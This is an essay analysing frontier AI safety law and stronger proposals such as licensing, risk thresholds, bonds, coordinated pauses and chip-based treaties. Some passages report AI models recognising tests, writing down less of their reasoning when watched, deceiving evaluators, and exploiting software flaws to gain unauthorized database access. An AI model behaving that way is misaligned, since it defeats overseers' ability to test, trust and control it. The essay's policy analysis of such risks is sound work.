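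Illinois requires developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, the one major duty that the other two states lack. It is the first state to do so, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the framework and audit duties begin a year after the rest of the law. Some delay makes sense because an auditor needs a framework to audit, but large developers already had to publish one in California.

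### Whether a developer may weaken its framework

The state laws make it illegal for a large developer to break its own published framework. A state attorney general can now sue a company that ignores its safety policy, whereas before these laws the company risked mainly embarrassment. Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. California protects safety staff who report violations from retaliation, which matters because outsiders would rarely see a breach.

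As the statutes are worded, though, a developer may lawfully weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification, and neither state requires the justification to be a good one. Suppose Alder, the hypothetical developer, has promised to run its nerve-agent filter on any model that can guide a novice through seven of the ten steps, and its new model can do so. If Alder releases the model without the filter, it breaks the law. If it first raises the threshold to all ten steps, it can release the model without the filter the next day, and it has 30 days from the change to publish the new framework and the justification.

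Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) also objects that a company can discard a commitment simply by publishing an updated policy. The advocacy group adds that a developer could admit in its framework to doing almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. SB 53 does not require a developer to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it identifies in a model already on sale, unless the developer's own framework does.

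Some protection remains. Alder has to change the framework before the release, because a later change would not excuse an earlier breach. By the day of release it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, so an attentive reader could ask why a model this capable has no filter. The main pressure on Alder is still the risk of embarrassment, which it can no longer avoid by keeping quiet.

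New York gave its regulators slightly more influence than California did. Developers must describe their methods "in detail", and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can require further reports. Both states ask for summaries of the risks from in-house use every three months. A developer can choose another reasonable schedule in California by informing the state, but in New York the office must agree to it.

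The Illinois audits will make undisclosed violations easier to detect. They will do much less about weak promises, because a developer that has promised little can easily pass an audit of its compliance.

### Anthropic's separate compliance framework

Anthropic has written two safety documents, the Responsible Scaling Policy and a "frontier compliance framework" for its legal duties. Nathan Calvin criticized the compliance framework as weaker, with nothing binding on internal use. Calvin, quoted by thezvi, says Anthropic was the first company to separate the two documents. OpenAI also keeps its legal compliance document separate from its Preparedness Framework.

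If Calvin's description is right, the split shows how little a law of this kind can require. SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer manages the risks of internal use, but a developer can satisfy this with a general description and no promise it could later break. The more ambitious commitments then go in the voluntary policy, where breaking one may not bring a fine.

A court might not accept that separation. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy arguably fits that definition too. An attorney general could also treat a false claim about following the voluntary policy as a misleading statement about risk management. But either argument would be hard to use against a company that drops a promise openly, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

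Amodei defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility, which is a reasonable argument. If a state fines companies for breaking their own promises but not for promising little, a sensible company will promise less, and a second document lets it keep announcing ambitious goals. But the state can then enforce only the commitments that the company was least worried about keeping.

### The duties that lawmakers removed

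California's first attempt, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, was much stricter. Before training one of the largest models, a developer would have needed the ability to shut it down fully. The bill would also have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million, and required annual independent audits. For the most serious violations, the state could have sought penalties of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 per cent for repeat violations.

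Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models proved just as dangerous. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) describes SB 53 as the successor to the vetoed bill. SB 53 kept the compute threshold that Newsom had criticized but dropped the shutdown requirement, the release ban and the audits. Lawmakers therefore responded far more to his complaint about burdens than to his complaint about which models the bill covered.

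New York's legislature also passed a release ban. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Developers also had to put appropriate safeguards in place before release and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The attorney general could seek fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and could seek a court order against violations.

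Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to replace most of it. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates the final amendment to 27 March 2026. The original text was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, so the release ban appears to have been in force for about a week in March. The amendment removed the ban, the duty to have appropriate safeguards and the attorney general's power to seek court orders against violations. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment also cut the maximum fines by 90 per cent.

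The amended law widens the range of risks a developer has to write about. It lowers the casualty threshold from 100 to more than 50 and adds the risk that a model escapes control. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that it also drops a requirement that the harm be a probable consequence of the developer's activities. These changes do not replace the duty to hold back a model that is too dangerous.

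The original ban also had a weakness, because a court would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant for a new technology with few settled standards. But judges apply such words elsewhere, and a developer would at least have had to prepare for an outsider to judge its decision, whereas under the amended law it mainly has to show that it followed its own rules.

### The penalty in hours of revenue

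The fines are too small to make a developer wait. A quarter has about 2,190 hours, so a developer with quarterly revenue of *Q* earns about *Q*/2,190 an hour. The table uses illustrative round figures.

| Revenue in a quarter | Revenue in an hour | Time to earn $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $125 million, a yearly rate at the legal minimum | $57,000 | 17.5 hours |
| $1 billion | $457,000 | 2.2 hours |
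| $10 billion | $4.6 million | 13 minutes |

Even New York's original $30 million fine would have equaled less than seven hours of revenue for the largest of these developers. SB 1047 would have based fines on the cost of training compute, so they would have been larger for models that cost more to train. For a model whose training compute cost $1 billion, the state could have sought $100 million for a first serious violation, or about 22 hours of the same developer's revenue.

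In the earlier waiting calculation, a three-month delay cost the developer $1.5 billion. Even if a state caught every violation, it would have to prove 1,500 of them at $1 million each to match that. The laws set the maximum fine per violation but don't explain how to count violations when a developer breaks a promise for three months or with millions of customers. A generous count would raise the total, but a developer is unlikely to delay a product because of that possibility.

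New York also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the most developed federal proposal, H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* explains that the act turns one part of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, into a separate bill. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 9 September.

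The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) builds on the states' method and fills several of its gaps. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which could stop developers from weakening their frameworks below that minimum. Large developers would need annual compliance audits. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the department.

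The verifier would check whether the framework and safeguards are adequate, which is a harder test than whether the developer follows them. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier would report to the developer and the government together at least every six months and recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it will do, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether that is enough. The bill sets no specific fine for refusing a correction, although the department might make some corrections mandatory through its rules.

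Unlike the state laws, the FRONTIER Act would let a named official block a release. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier that reached the same conclusion would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours.

The procedure has two stages, a provisional order and a final order. Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on Alder on 1 March. Alder has until 11 March to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order expires by 15 April unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order, which lasts 90 days. To renew the final order, the Secretary must make a new finding based on the facts at the time. Alder can challenge a final order in court, but the challenge does not automatically suspend the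 order. Anyone who violates an order faces a fine of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully faces up to ten years in prison.

The fine alone would still be too small to ensure compliance in the case of the model in the waiting calculation, which earns $500 million a month, or about $16 million a day. The possibility of prison and an immediate court order would do much more to make executives comply.

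How often the Secretary could use this power depends on the meaning of "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". The Secretary could argue that only the risk has to be present, not the disaster itself, so a model with a dangerous capability and poor safeguards would qualify today even if nobody is about to misuse it. A court might instead expect evidence that a disaster is approaching. On that reading, a model would go on sale if its developer could show neither that it is safe nor that it is seriously dangerous.

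*Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis of the bill, criticizes it for giving officials more information than they could act on. Developers would have to report stolen weights, loss of control over a model and some kinds of deception even if nobody was harmed, but officials could intervene only when a risk was catastrophic in scale. The criticism is fair, because reports of small incidents are useful mainly if someone can require a correction before a large one.

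The bill also would not require the largest developers to have a licensed verifier until at least a year after the department licensed the first one with room for a client, so slow licensing would postpone the duty indefinitely. The department could raise the compute and spending thresholds but not lower them. As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models may need less compute than the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, and only Congress could extend the law to them.

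Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes another Senate bill, by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, that would make developers above a compute threshold submit their models for government testing before release. A developer that refused could not sell its model, whereas under the FRONTIER Act a developer can sell unless the Secretary intervenes.

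### Pre-emption, Anthropic's draft and the White House Accord

The FRONTIER Act would pre-empt, or override, state law by barring states from enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure, outside audits or incident reports for catastrophic risks. These are the central duties in all three state laws. State attorneys general could instead receive the federal reports and sue under the federal act.

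The bill does not delay pre-emption, but it would give developers a year to publish a federal framework. Unless courts read "new" as exempting existing state laws, developers could spend most of that year under neither a state nor a federal duty. Lawmakers could easily avoid this gap by delaying pre-emption until the federal duties begin.

A direct state ban on releasing dangerous models, like the one New York removed, may survive pre-emption by the bill. The bill's list of pre-empted subjects includes requirements to obtain outside approval before release, but does not clearly cover a simple prohibition. Critics of a draft bill that Anthropic sent to Congress believe that draft would rule out such bans. Calvin objected to language that seemed intended to keep states from blocking dangerous releases, and to what he called an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a release.

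The draft had leaked by October 2026. thezvi described it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Because it would override so much state law, thezvi thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Calvin acknowledged that it also contained good provisions. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. He also pointed out that in June he had publicly called for giving the government the power to block releases, and that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than California passed. Someone can support such a power in principle and still want a high bar for using it, but a high bar would make the power much less useful against a model whose danger is still uncertain.

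The Trump administration has preferred voluntary measures. National Law Review notes that the president signed an executive order against state AI regulation days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. Mollenkamp, writing for CQ-Roll Call, reports that a later order set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. In September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

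| Federal measure | Could anyone block a release? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Yes: the Commerce Secretary, for an imminent catastrophic risk | In committee on 9 September 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Yes, but critics say only above a very high bar | A draft sent to Congress, public by October 2026 |
| White House Accord | No, apart from the companies themselves | Signed on 29 September 2026; voluntary |

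The accord resembles the state laws, but it carries no fines, and a company can leave it without breaking the law. An outside auditor could still find problems that a company had missed, and a board committee could act on them.

### The case for disclosure first

Supporters of the state laws argue that lawmakers don't yet know enough to write detailed safety rules. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, call this an evidence dilemma, because acting too early may entrench rules that do not work and waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Disclosure requirements let governments act while they are still learning. Companies, which have most of the technical knowledge, design the safeguards and publish their evidence, and the government uses what it learns to write better rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also argues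 for starting with mandatory transparency, since the technology changes faster than lawmakers can revise detailed requirements.

This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but a weaker one for requiring only disclosure. Newsom said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough". The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend annual updates to the definitions of the models and companies it covers, but it specifies no evidence or date that would trigger a duty to have safeguards. To create that duty, lawmakers would have to pass a new bill against the same opposition that defeated SB 1047.

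Singer and colleagues report that models have since found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. They don't regard SB 53 as the final step. The case for waiting is also harder to make now that such incidents have occurred.

Sources also disagree about how much the state can verify. Singer and colleagues write that the approach empowers government bodies to check companies' claims, while Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that SB 53 gives them no systematic way to do so. The statute's provisions mostly support this objection. Officials receive incident reports and summaries of internal risks, and whistleblowers can contact the attorney general, but the law doesn't require anyone to inspect a developer that appears to be behaving well.

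### The case against the state laws

Industry groups argued that even these requirements would go too far. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* reports three objections from the AI Alliance Association to New York's original bill. The association argued that the law would discourage developers from sharing models openly, because they cannot foresee every harmful use. It also said that companies might stop offering advanced models in New York, and that the paperwork would take staff away from finding and reducing risks.

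The objection about unforeseeable harm was somewhat persuasive against the release ban, especially for open models, which a developer can't recall once people have copied them. It is weak against the final law, which concerns foreseeable risks and lets developers choose their own safeguards. The threat to withdraw from New York is also less credible now that California and Illinois have similar laws, since a company would have to give up customers in all three states to avoid such laws.

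The worry about paperwork is more serious, and it resembles Karnofsky's complaint about rigid commitments, but the extra work is modest for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. California lets a developer meet the model-report requirement with the system card it may already publish, and the largest companies had safety frameworks before any state required them.

Companies also complain about having to follow different rules in each state. Levi and colleagues call the laws an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine describes them as substantially harmonized and, in effect, a national standard. The second description is more accurate for the main duties, because the thresholds match and a developer that reports incidents within New York's 72 hours will also meet California's 15-day deadline. A single federal law would be simpler, but the savings would be small. They are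 a poor reason to override state laws before federal duties are ready to replace them.

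## Proposals for stronger conditional obligations

Developers still write their own capability thresholds under the state laws and the EU's Code of Practice, and none of these rules makes them wait for official approval before a release. Researchers, campaigners and some developers have proposed stricter arrangements. Most would either give the decision to someone other than the developer or change what the developer loses by going ahead too soon.

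During the debate over California's SB 1047, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three options: companies could make voluntary promises, governments could require companies to write promises and keep them, or governments could write the rules themselves. The author preferred the second option because nobody yet knew enough about which capabilities to look for, how to test for them or how to limit the harm. California, New York and Illinois have since taken roughly that approach. The stronger proposals mostly move towards having governments write the rules.

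### Licensing by tier

Under a tiered licence, a regulator sorts models by how dangerous they are, and developers need its permission above a certain tier. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, proposes four levels for each kind of risk and defines each level by tasks a model can do, which leaves less room for interpretation than phrases such as "significant uplift". In the example for autonomous models, a Level 1 model can write a simple program to collect weather data, and a Level 3 model can do all the work of an entry-level researcher. A Level 4 model can automate AI research from start to finish, or is so stealthy that tests cannot rule out attempts to undermine human control.

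A model belongs to a level if it can do at least one of the listed tasks, or another task of similar difficulty or consequence. Ayobami notes that Meta's framework, by contrast, required safeguards only if a model had every capability needed for an attack.

The regulator would cover all developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, and could add individual projects above 10^24 if they looked dangerous. A developer with a Level 3 model would have to reduce the risk to "medium" before release. If it expected a model to reach Level 4 before the next round of tests, it would have to stop development until it had adequate safeguards. It would also need a licence to release a Level 4 model. To get one, it would submit test results obtained by approved methods, a plan for shutting the model down quickly, and evidence that the weights were secure.

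The weakest point is the evidence, because the regulator would decide on the licence largely from test results, and Level 4 includes models whose dangerous behaviour tests cannot detect. This problem has already arisen. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that safety testers found OpenAI's Astra could recognise a test about half the time and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it.

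Outside auditors could improve the evidence, but not enough for now. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance and describes the top two as not yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

A regulator can still act on poor evidence if the developer bears the burden of proof. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes applying this rule before training as well as before release. Companies would at first notify the government of large training runs, then submit a safety case for each one, and eventually need approval to start. A run would not go ahead unless regulators were satisfied that the risk was low enough. Governments could enforce this by letting only compliant companies accumulate the chips needed for such a run. However,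 regulators would sometimes block a harmless model because nobody could prove that it was safe.

Licensing also has to deal with models that need safeguards nobody has invented yet. Ayobami would withhold the licence until the safeguard exists. This rule is clear, but the regulator might have to refuse a valuable product for years without knowing whether a safeguard will ever exist, and he does not explain how the regulator would withstand the political pressure. He would also introduce the scheme in three phases, starting with reporting and ending with licences and penalties, but he sets no dates, so a government could adopt the plan and never reach the third phase.

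A single licence for "release" can also obscure differences in who may use a model and whether they may download it. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would regulate access as well as capability. Anyone could download deliberately limited models for learning. More capable research models would require registration, and only vetted organisations could use frontier models, which they could not download. They cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a downloadable model for less than $200, so testing the original reveals little about altered copies.

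The companies' own proposals are less complete. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's plan for federal rules for specifying the pre-emption of state law far more fully than the thresholds, the measurement methods or the assessors. Eight days after OpenAI's plan, Anthropic proposed a government testing regime modelled on aviation regulation. As summarised in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, it would require regular risk reports and a published review by at least one independent evaluator.

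### Deriving a threshold from a tolerated risk

Ayobami doesn't explain why a task belongs at Level 3 rather than Level 2. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose settling such questions by starting from the harm. The regulator or company first sets a limit on how likely a given harm may be, then builds a risk model tracing the steps from an AI system's capabilities to that harm. It uses the risk model to work out the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring the risk back below it.

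Suppose a regulator decides that no AI model may add more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which British regulators treated the same probability as unacceptable for accidents of that size in the transport of dangerous substances. The other figures here are invented:

- Ten people a year without expertise each make one serious attempt with the model's help.
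- An attempt has five stages, and the attacker must complete all of them.
- One in ten completed attacks kills at least 1,000 people.

If an attacker completes each stage with probability *p*, and the stages are independent, the yearly probability of the disaster is about

10 × *p*^5 × 0.1 = *p*^5.

Without the model, the same people might complete each stage 5 per cent of the time, so their chance of completing all five would be about 1 in 3 million, which is small enough to ignore. The limit is therefore reached when *p*^5 = 1/10,000, which gives *p* ≈ 0.16. Safeguards become mandatory once tests show that novices using the model complete a typical stage about 16 per cent of the time.

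The same calculation shows how effective the safeguards must be. If the next model raises the success rate to 30 per cent at each stage, the yearly probability is 0.3^5, or about 1 in 400, 24 times the limit. To meet the limit, the safeguards would have to stop about 96 per cent of attackers from getting the model's help. Company policies rarely include such a figure, so a developer can call almost any filter adequate.

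The risk model is far more sensitive to the assumption that the stages are independent than to the number of attackers. If there are 100 attackers a year instead of ten, the threshold falls only from 16 to 10 per cent, because each attacker still has to complete five stages. But an attacker persistent enough to complete one stage will probably do better at the others too. In the extreme case, where anyone who completes one stage completes them all, a 16 per cent success rate at each stage means 16 per cent of attempts succeed, and the yearly probability of disaster is also about 16 per cent.

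Koessler and colleagues consider unreliable estimates the main objection to their method. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the knowledge is split between companies, which understand the models, and governments, which have intelligence about the attackers. They recommend using risk limits, for now, to inform capability thresholds but not to determine them. This is sensible, but it makes the method much less binding, because a company can always find another consideration that outweighs an inconvenient estimate.

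A company would also have an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators could check the figures or require a different outside assessor to estimate each stage of an attack. Using separate assessors would make the result harder to manipulate, but they could miss the connections between stages that matter so much in the example, and someone would still have to combine their estimates.

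Limits in other industries vary too widely to be much help in choosing this one. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the survey found that regulators accept yearly probabilities ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

It is also unclear what the added risk should be measured against. If rivals already sell models that help attackers, a new model may add very little risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to, but they do not settle which baseline to use. A regulator could avoid part of the problem by setting one limit for the whole industry. Otherwise, ten developers could each use the full allowance in the example and together create a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000.

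### Compute, capability, risk and revenue compared

| Trigger | How easy it is to measure | How a developer could game it | How quickly it becomes outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Easy, even before training | Train less and let the model compute for longer on each answer | Quickly, as training methods improve |
| Capability | Hard, and only once there is a model to test | Test late, prompt the model poorly or reinterpret the results | Slowly, though individual tests soon become too easy |
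| Estimated risk | Hardest, because it also depends on attackers and society's defences | Choose favourable assumptions | The limit can last, but the estimate needs constant revision |
| Revenue | Easy, from the previous year's accounts | Develop the model in a separate company or delay sales | Slowly, but it never tracked danger in the first place |

Koessler and colleagues would use compute to select models for closer scrutiny, capability to trigger the safeguards, and risk to help set the capability threshold. Revenue mainly indicates which developers can afford to comply. It is a poor measure of danger because a start-up with no sales could train a model that helps people build weapons.

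Compute thresholds become outdated quickly. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's illustration of a normal year, a capability that takes 10^26 calculations today will take about 10^25 in two years. After a little over four years it will take less than 10^24, and a model with that capability will fall outside even the wider range in which Ayobami's regulator could select individual projects.

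How a law combines its triggers may matter as much as which triggers it uses. Toh and Jain would place a system in the highest tier that any one of their measures indicates, so a developer would have to score low on all of them to avoid the higher tiers. Under the state laws, by contrast, a developer can avoid the fullest duties by staying below either the compute or the revenue threshold.

### Retroactive commitments

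Developers can also move a threshold as their models approach it. One response is a retroactive if-then commitment. The developer considers what it would have promised several years ago, before the capability existed and the promise became hard to keep, and acts as though it had made that promise.

Somebody writing in 2020 might have promised to pause development if a model deceived people or pretended to share its developers' values. Models have since done these things in experiments, or come close. By this argument, developers should now pause until safety researchers agree on which safeguards are needed and those safeguards are in place. Coming close is enough, because developers should restrict a model that might be dangerous before they have proof that it is.

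The idea is a useful check on self-serving revisions, but nobody can enforce a hypothetical promise. A developer could reply that in 2020 it would have promised something different, or that experience has shown that the old fear was exaggerated. The condition for resuming is also vague, because safety researchers may never agree.

A law could make the idea workable by holding each developer to the published framework it had on a certain date. A developer could loosen a threshold only if an outside body accepted its evidence for doing so. Alder could still argue for raising its nerve-agent threshold from seven steps to ten, but it would have to run the filter in the meantime. Anthropic would have had to persuade such a body before it dropped the ASL-4 security standard. Such a law would be hardest on the companies that had promised most, and new companies would learn to promise little, so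 it would also need a legal minimum.

### Bonds and compulsory insurance

Proposals to make developers put money at risk before release are much less developed. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require the frontier AI companies they buy from to have explicit insurance for AI-related risks. They also want governments to rule quickly on insurers' requests to exclude such risks from their policies. Under the purchasing rule, a developer without insurance could still sell to customers outside government.

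A stronger proposal is a compulsory bond, which Alder would deposit before releasing its model and recover only by proving to an independent assessor that the nerve-agent filter worked. In the earlier calculation, releasing a model three months early was worth $1.5 billion, and a fine had to exceed $7.5 billion to deter it because the regulator caught only one breach in five. A bond of slightly more than $1.5 billion would also deter it, because Alder would lose the money unless it proved compliance. If the assessor wrongly approved one bad filter in five, the bond would have to exceed $1.5 billion ÷ 0.8, or about $1.9 billion. At 5 per cent interest, tying up $1.5 billion for three months would cost an honest developer only about $19 million.

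Bonds therefore suit follow-up duties, since a developer otherwise loses nothing by finishing them late. Their main weakness is that a developer may treat the bond as the price of skipping the safeguard. A developer that has lost its whole deposit has no further financial reason to finish the work, so the law would also have to end its permission to sell. The assessor also needs an exact standard for the filter, or the two sides will argue over every refund.

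A flat bond of $1.5 billion would shut out most new companies. But the bond only has to exceed what the developer gains by releasing early, so a firm whose model earns $5 million a month would need to deposit just over $15 million to have the same incentive to wait three months. A bond of that size would deter small developers from releasing early, but it would not compensate the victims of a disaster.

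Insurance is better suited to compensation than to delaying deployment. Suppose the biological attack in the risk example would cost $100 billion. The expected loss is $10 million a year for a model exactly at the limit, and about $243 million a year for the model with a 30 per cent success rate and no safeguards. An insurer that priced the risk accurately would charge the developer about $19 million a month less if it installed the safeguards. That saving would give the developer little reason to delay a model that earns $500 million a month.

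Insurance would delay a model's release only if the law required cover and no insurer would provide it. Insurers would then act as private licensing authorities, using the same uncertain risk estimates as everybody else. They might also be unable to pay a claim of $100 billion. If the law capped the required cover at what insurers could pay, the public would bear any loss above the cap.

### Pausing together

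A developer that stops alone may lose customers to rivals that carry on. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, propose that a dangerous test result should stop the rivals too. Suppose Alder has a competitor called Birch. The scheme has five steps:

1. Alder tests its model for dangerous capabilities.
2. The model fails, and Alder pauses the relevant work.
3. Alder notifies Birch, which pauses similar work.
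4. The companies study the capability and put precautions in place.
5. Each resumes only when it meets agreed safety conditions.

Alder loses much less by waiting, because Birch cannot use the time to overtake it. The scheme is weakest at the first step, because a bad result now stops the whole industry, which gives every company more reason to test less rigorously or interpret the result generously. In one version of the scheme, a single auditor tests every company's models, which would help as long as the companies could not replace an auditor they found too strict.

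Support for a coordinated slowdown grew in 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

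*AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, sets out the three steps of Amodei's plan in detail. First, independent evaluators would get permanent, employee-like access to each company, which Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to provide. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits. Third, governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. The second step could include capability checkpoints. For example, if a model could exploit software flaws on its own at a certain success rate, its developer would have to show that the model met specified alignment standards before continuing. Anthropic's safety policy recommends strong safeguards for the whole industry, but the company will not commit to them alone. A shared checkpoint would remove its stated reason for refusing.

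Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is currently winning the race. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that new companies could not afford the regulatory burden. It also reports that Anthropic has hired Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. The risk of losing a contract that large may make Accenture hesitate to report unfavorable findings.

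Amodei considers regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective way to set the pace. This partly answers the objection that companies keep the final decision, because regulation would take it away from them. As for newcomers, Belfield argues that a compute threshold affects only the few companies that can afford frontier training, and that compliance is a small part of the cost of that training.

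Whether pacing protects the leading companies also depends on its form. If every company has to stop at the same capability level until it has safeguards, those behind can catch up with the leader. A limit on how fast each company may improve its models would preserve the leader's advantage. The charge that Amodei wants a cartel is therefore much stronger against a limit on the rate of improvement than against a shared stopping point.

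### Antitrust limits on coordination

US antitrust law makes some of these agreements risky. The Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and bare restrictions on output, as illegal without considering their benefits. For other collaborations, they weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight warn that a court could see a pacing agreement as a restriction on output, in which case even a good safety reason would probably not make it legal. Companies would face less legal risk if they jointly funded safety research and each set its own timetable, but this approach would not guarantee that any of them slowed down.

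Amodei acknowledges the problem and suggests government mediation or antitrust waivers. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

Companies can do a good deal without an exemption. Each can host embedded evaluators and adopt stricter safeguards without any agreement with competitors. An exemption matters mainly for a private promise to slow down together, which is also the arrangement most open to abuse. Companies would have much less need to agree with one another if Congress wrote the checkpoints into law, but that doesn't help until Congress acts. thezvi reports that Amodei's follow-up essay listed five elements he thinks legislation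 should contain at a minimum.

### Foreign competitors and conditional treaties

Domestic rules do not bind developers in other countries, and Ayobami acknowledges that companies might move abroad to avoid them. He leaves both problems to future work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have less capable American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. This is a good reason to expect the American lead to shrink less than critics fear, but it does not show that the lead would survive a long pause, since Chinese companies also do their own research.

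Amodei would seek agreements with rival states in order of difficulty. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, possibly through a global standards body. A speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves would be harder still, and a full pause would be the hardest. Toh and Jain also want an international standards body, which would publish the criteria for each tier and specify the evidence a developer must provide.

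A state will keep such an agreement only if it can tell whether the other side is keeping it. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects to Amodei's comparison with the SALT treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance.

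Belfield proposes attaching the conditions to AI chips, which inspectors can count. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for frontier developers. Governments would first give each chip an identity number and enter it in a registry. They would then track who held the chips, with random audits, and later add security features to the hardware. Auditors could also send coded challenges to random chips. A late reply would suggest that somebody was using the chip for an undeclared training run.

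A country that left the treaty would lose its chip supply, a penalty that a simple promise lacks. This would do little to deter a country that could make enough advanced chips itself. Belfield also concedes that his case would be much weaker if developers found far more efficient algorithms or learned to spread training across many sites. He expects building these institutions could take years or decades, whereas OpenAI's models went from High to Critical cyber capability in seven months.

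Cutting off a rival's chips may not persuade it to stop racing either. The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, both countries would prefer to pause but fear that the other will cheat, a problem that a verifiable treaty could fix. In another, the leader pauses while the country behind races to overtake it. The researchers found that this second outcome ends when the country behind comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when its supply of chips falls. If they are right, sharing evidence of dangerous incidents could do more than export controls to make a treaty possible.

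## Drug approvals that leave the confirming trial until later

Medicines regulators already have the power that AI licensing schemes would create. In the United States, a company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Ordinarily, the company must first prove that the medicine works. Since 1992, the FDA has also offered a faster route, accelerated approval, which lets a company start selling on early evidence but requires it to complete the proof afterwards. Three decades of records show how often companies have met that requirement.

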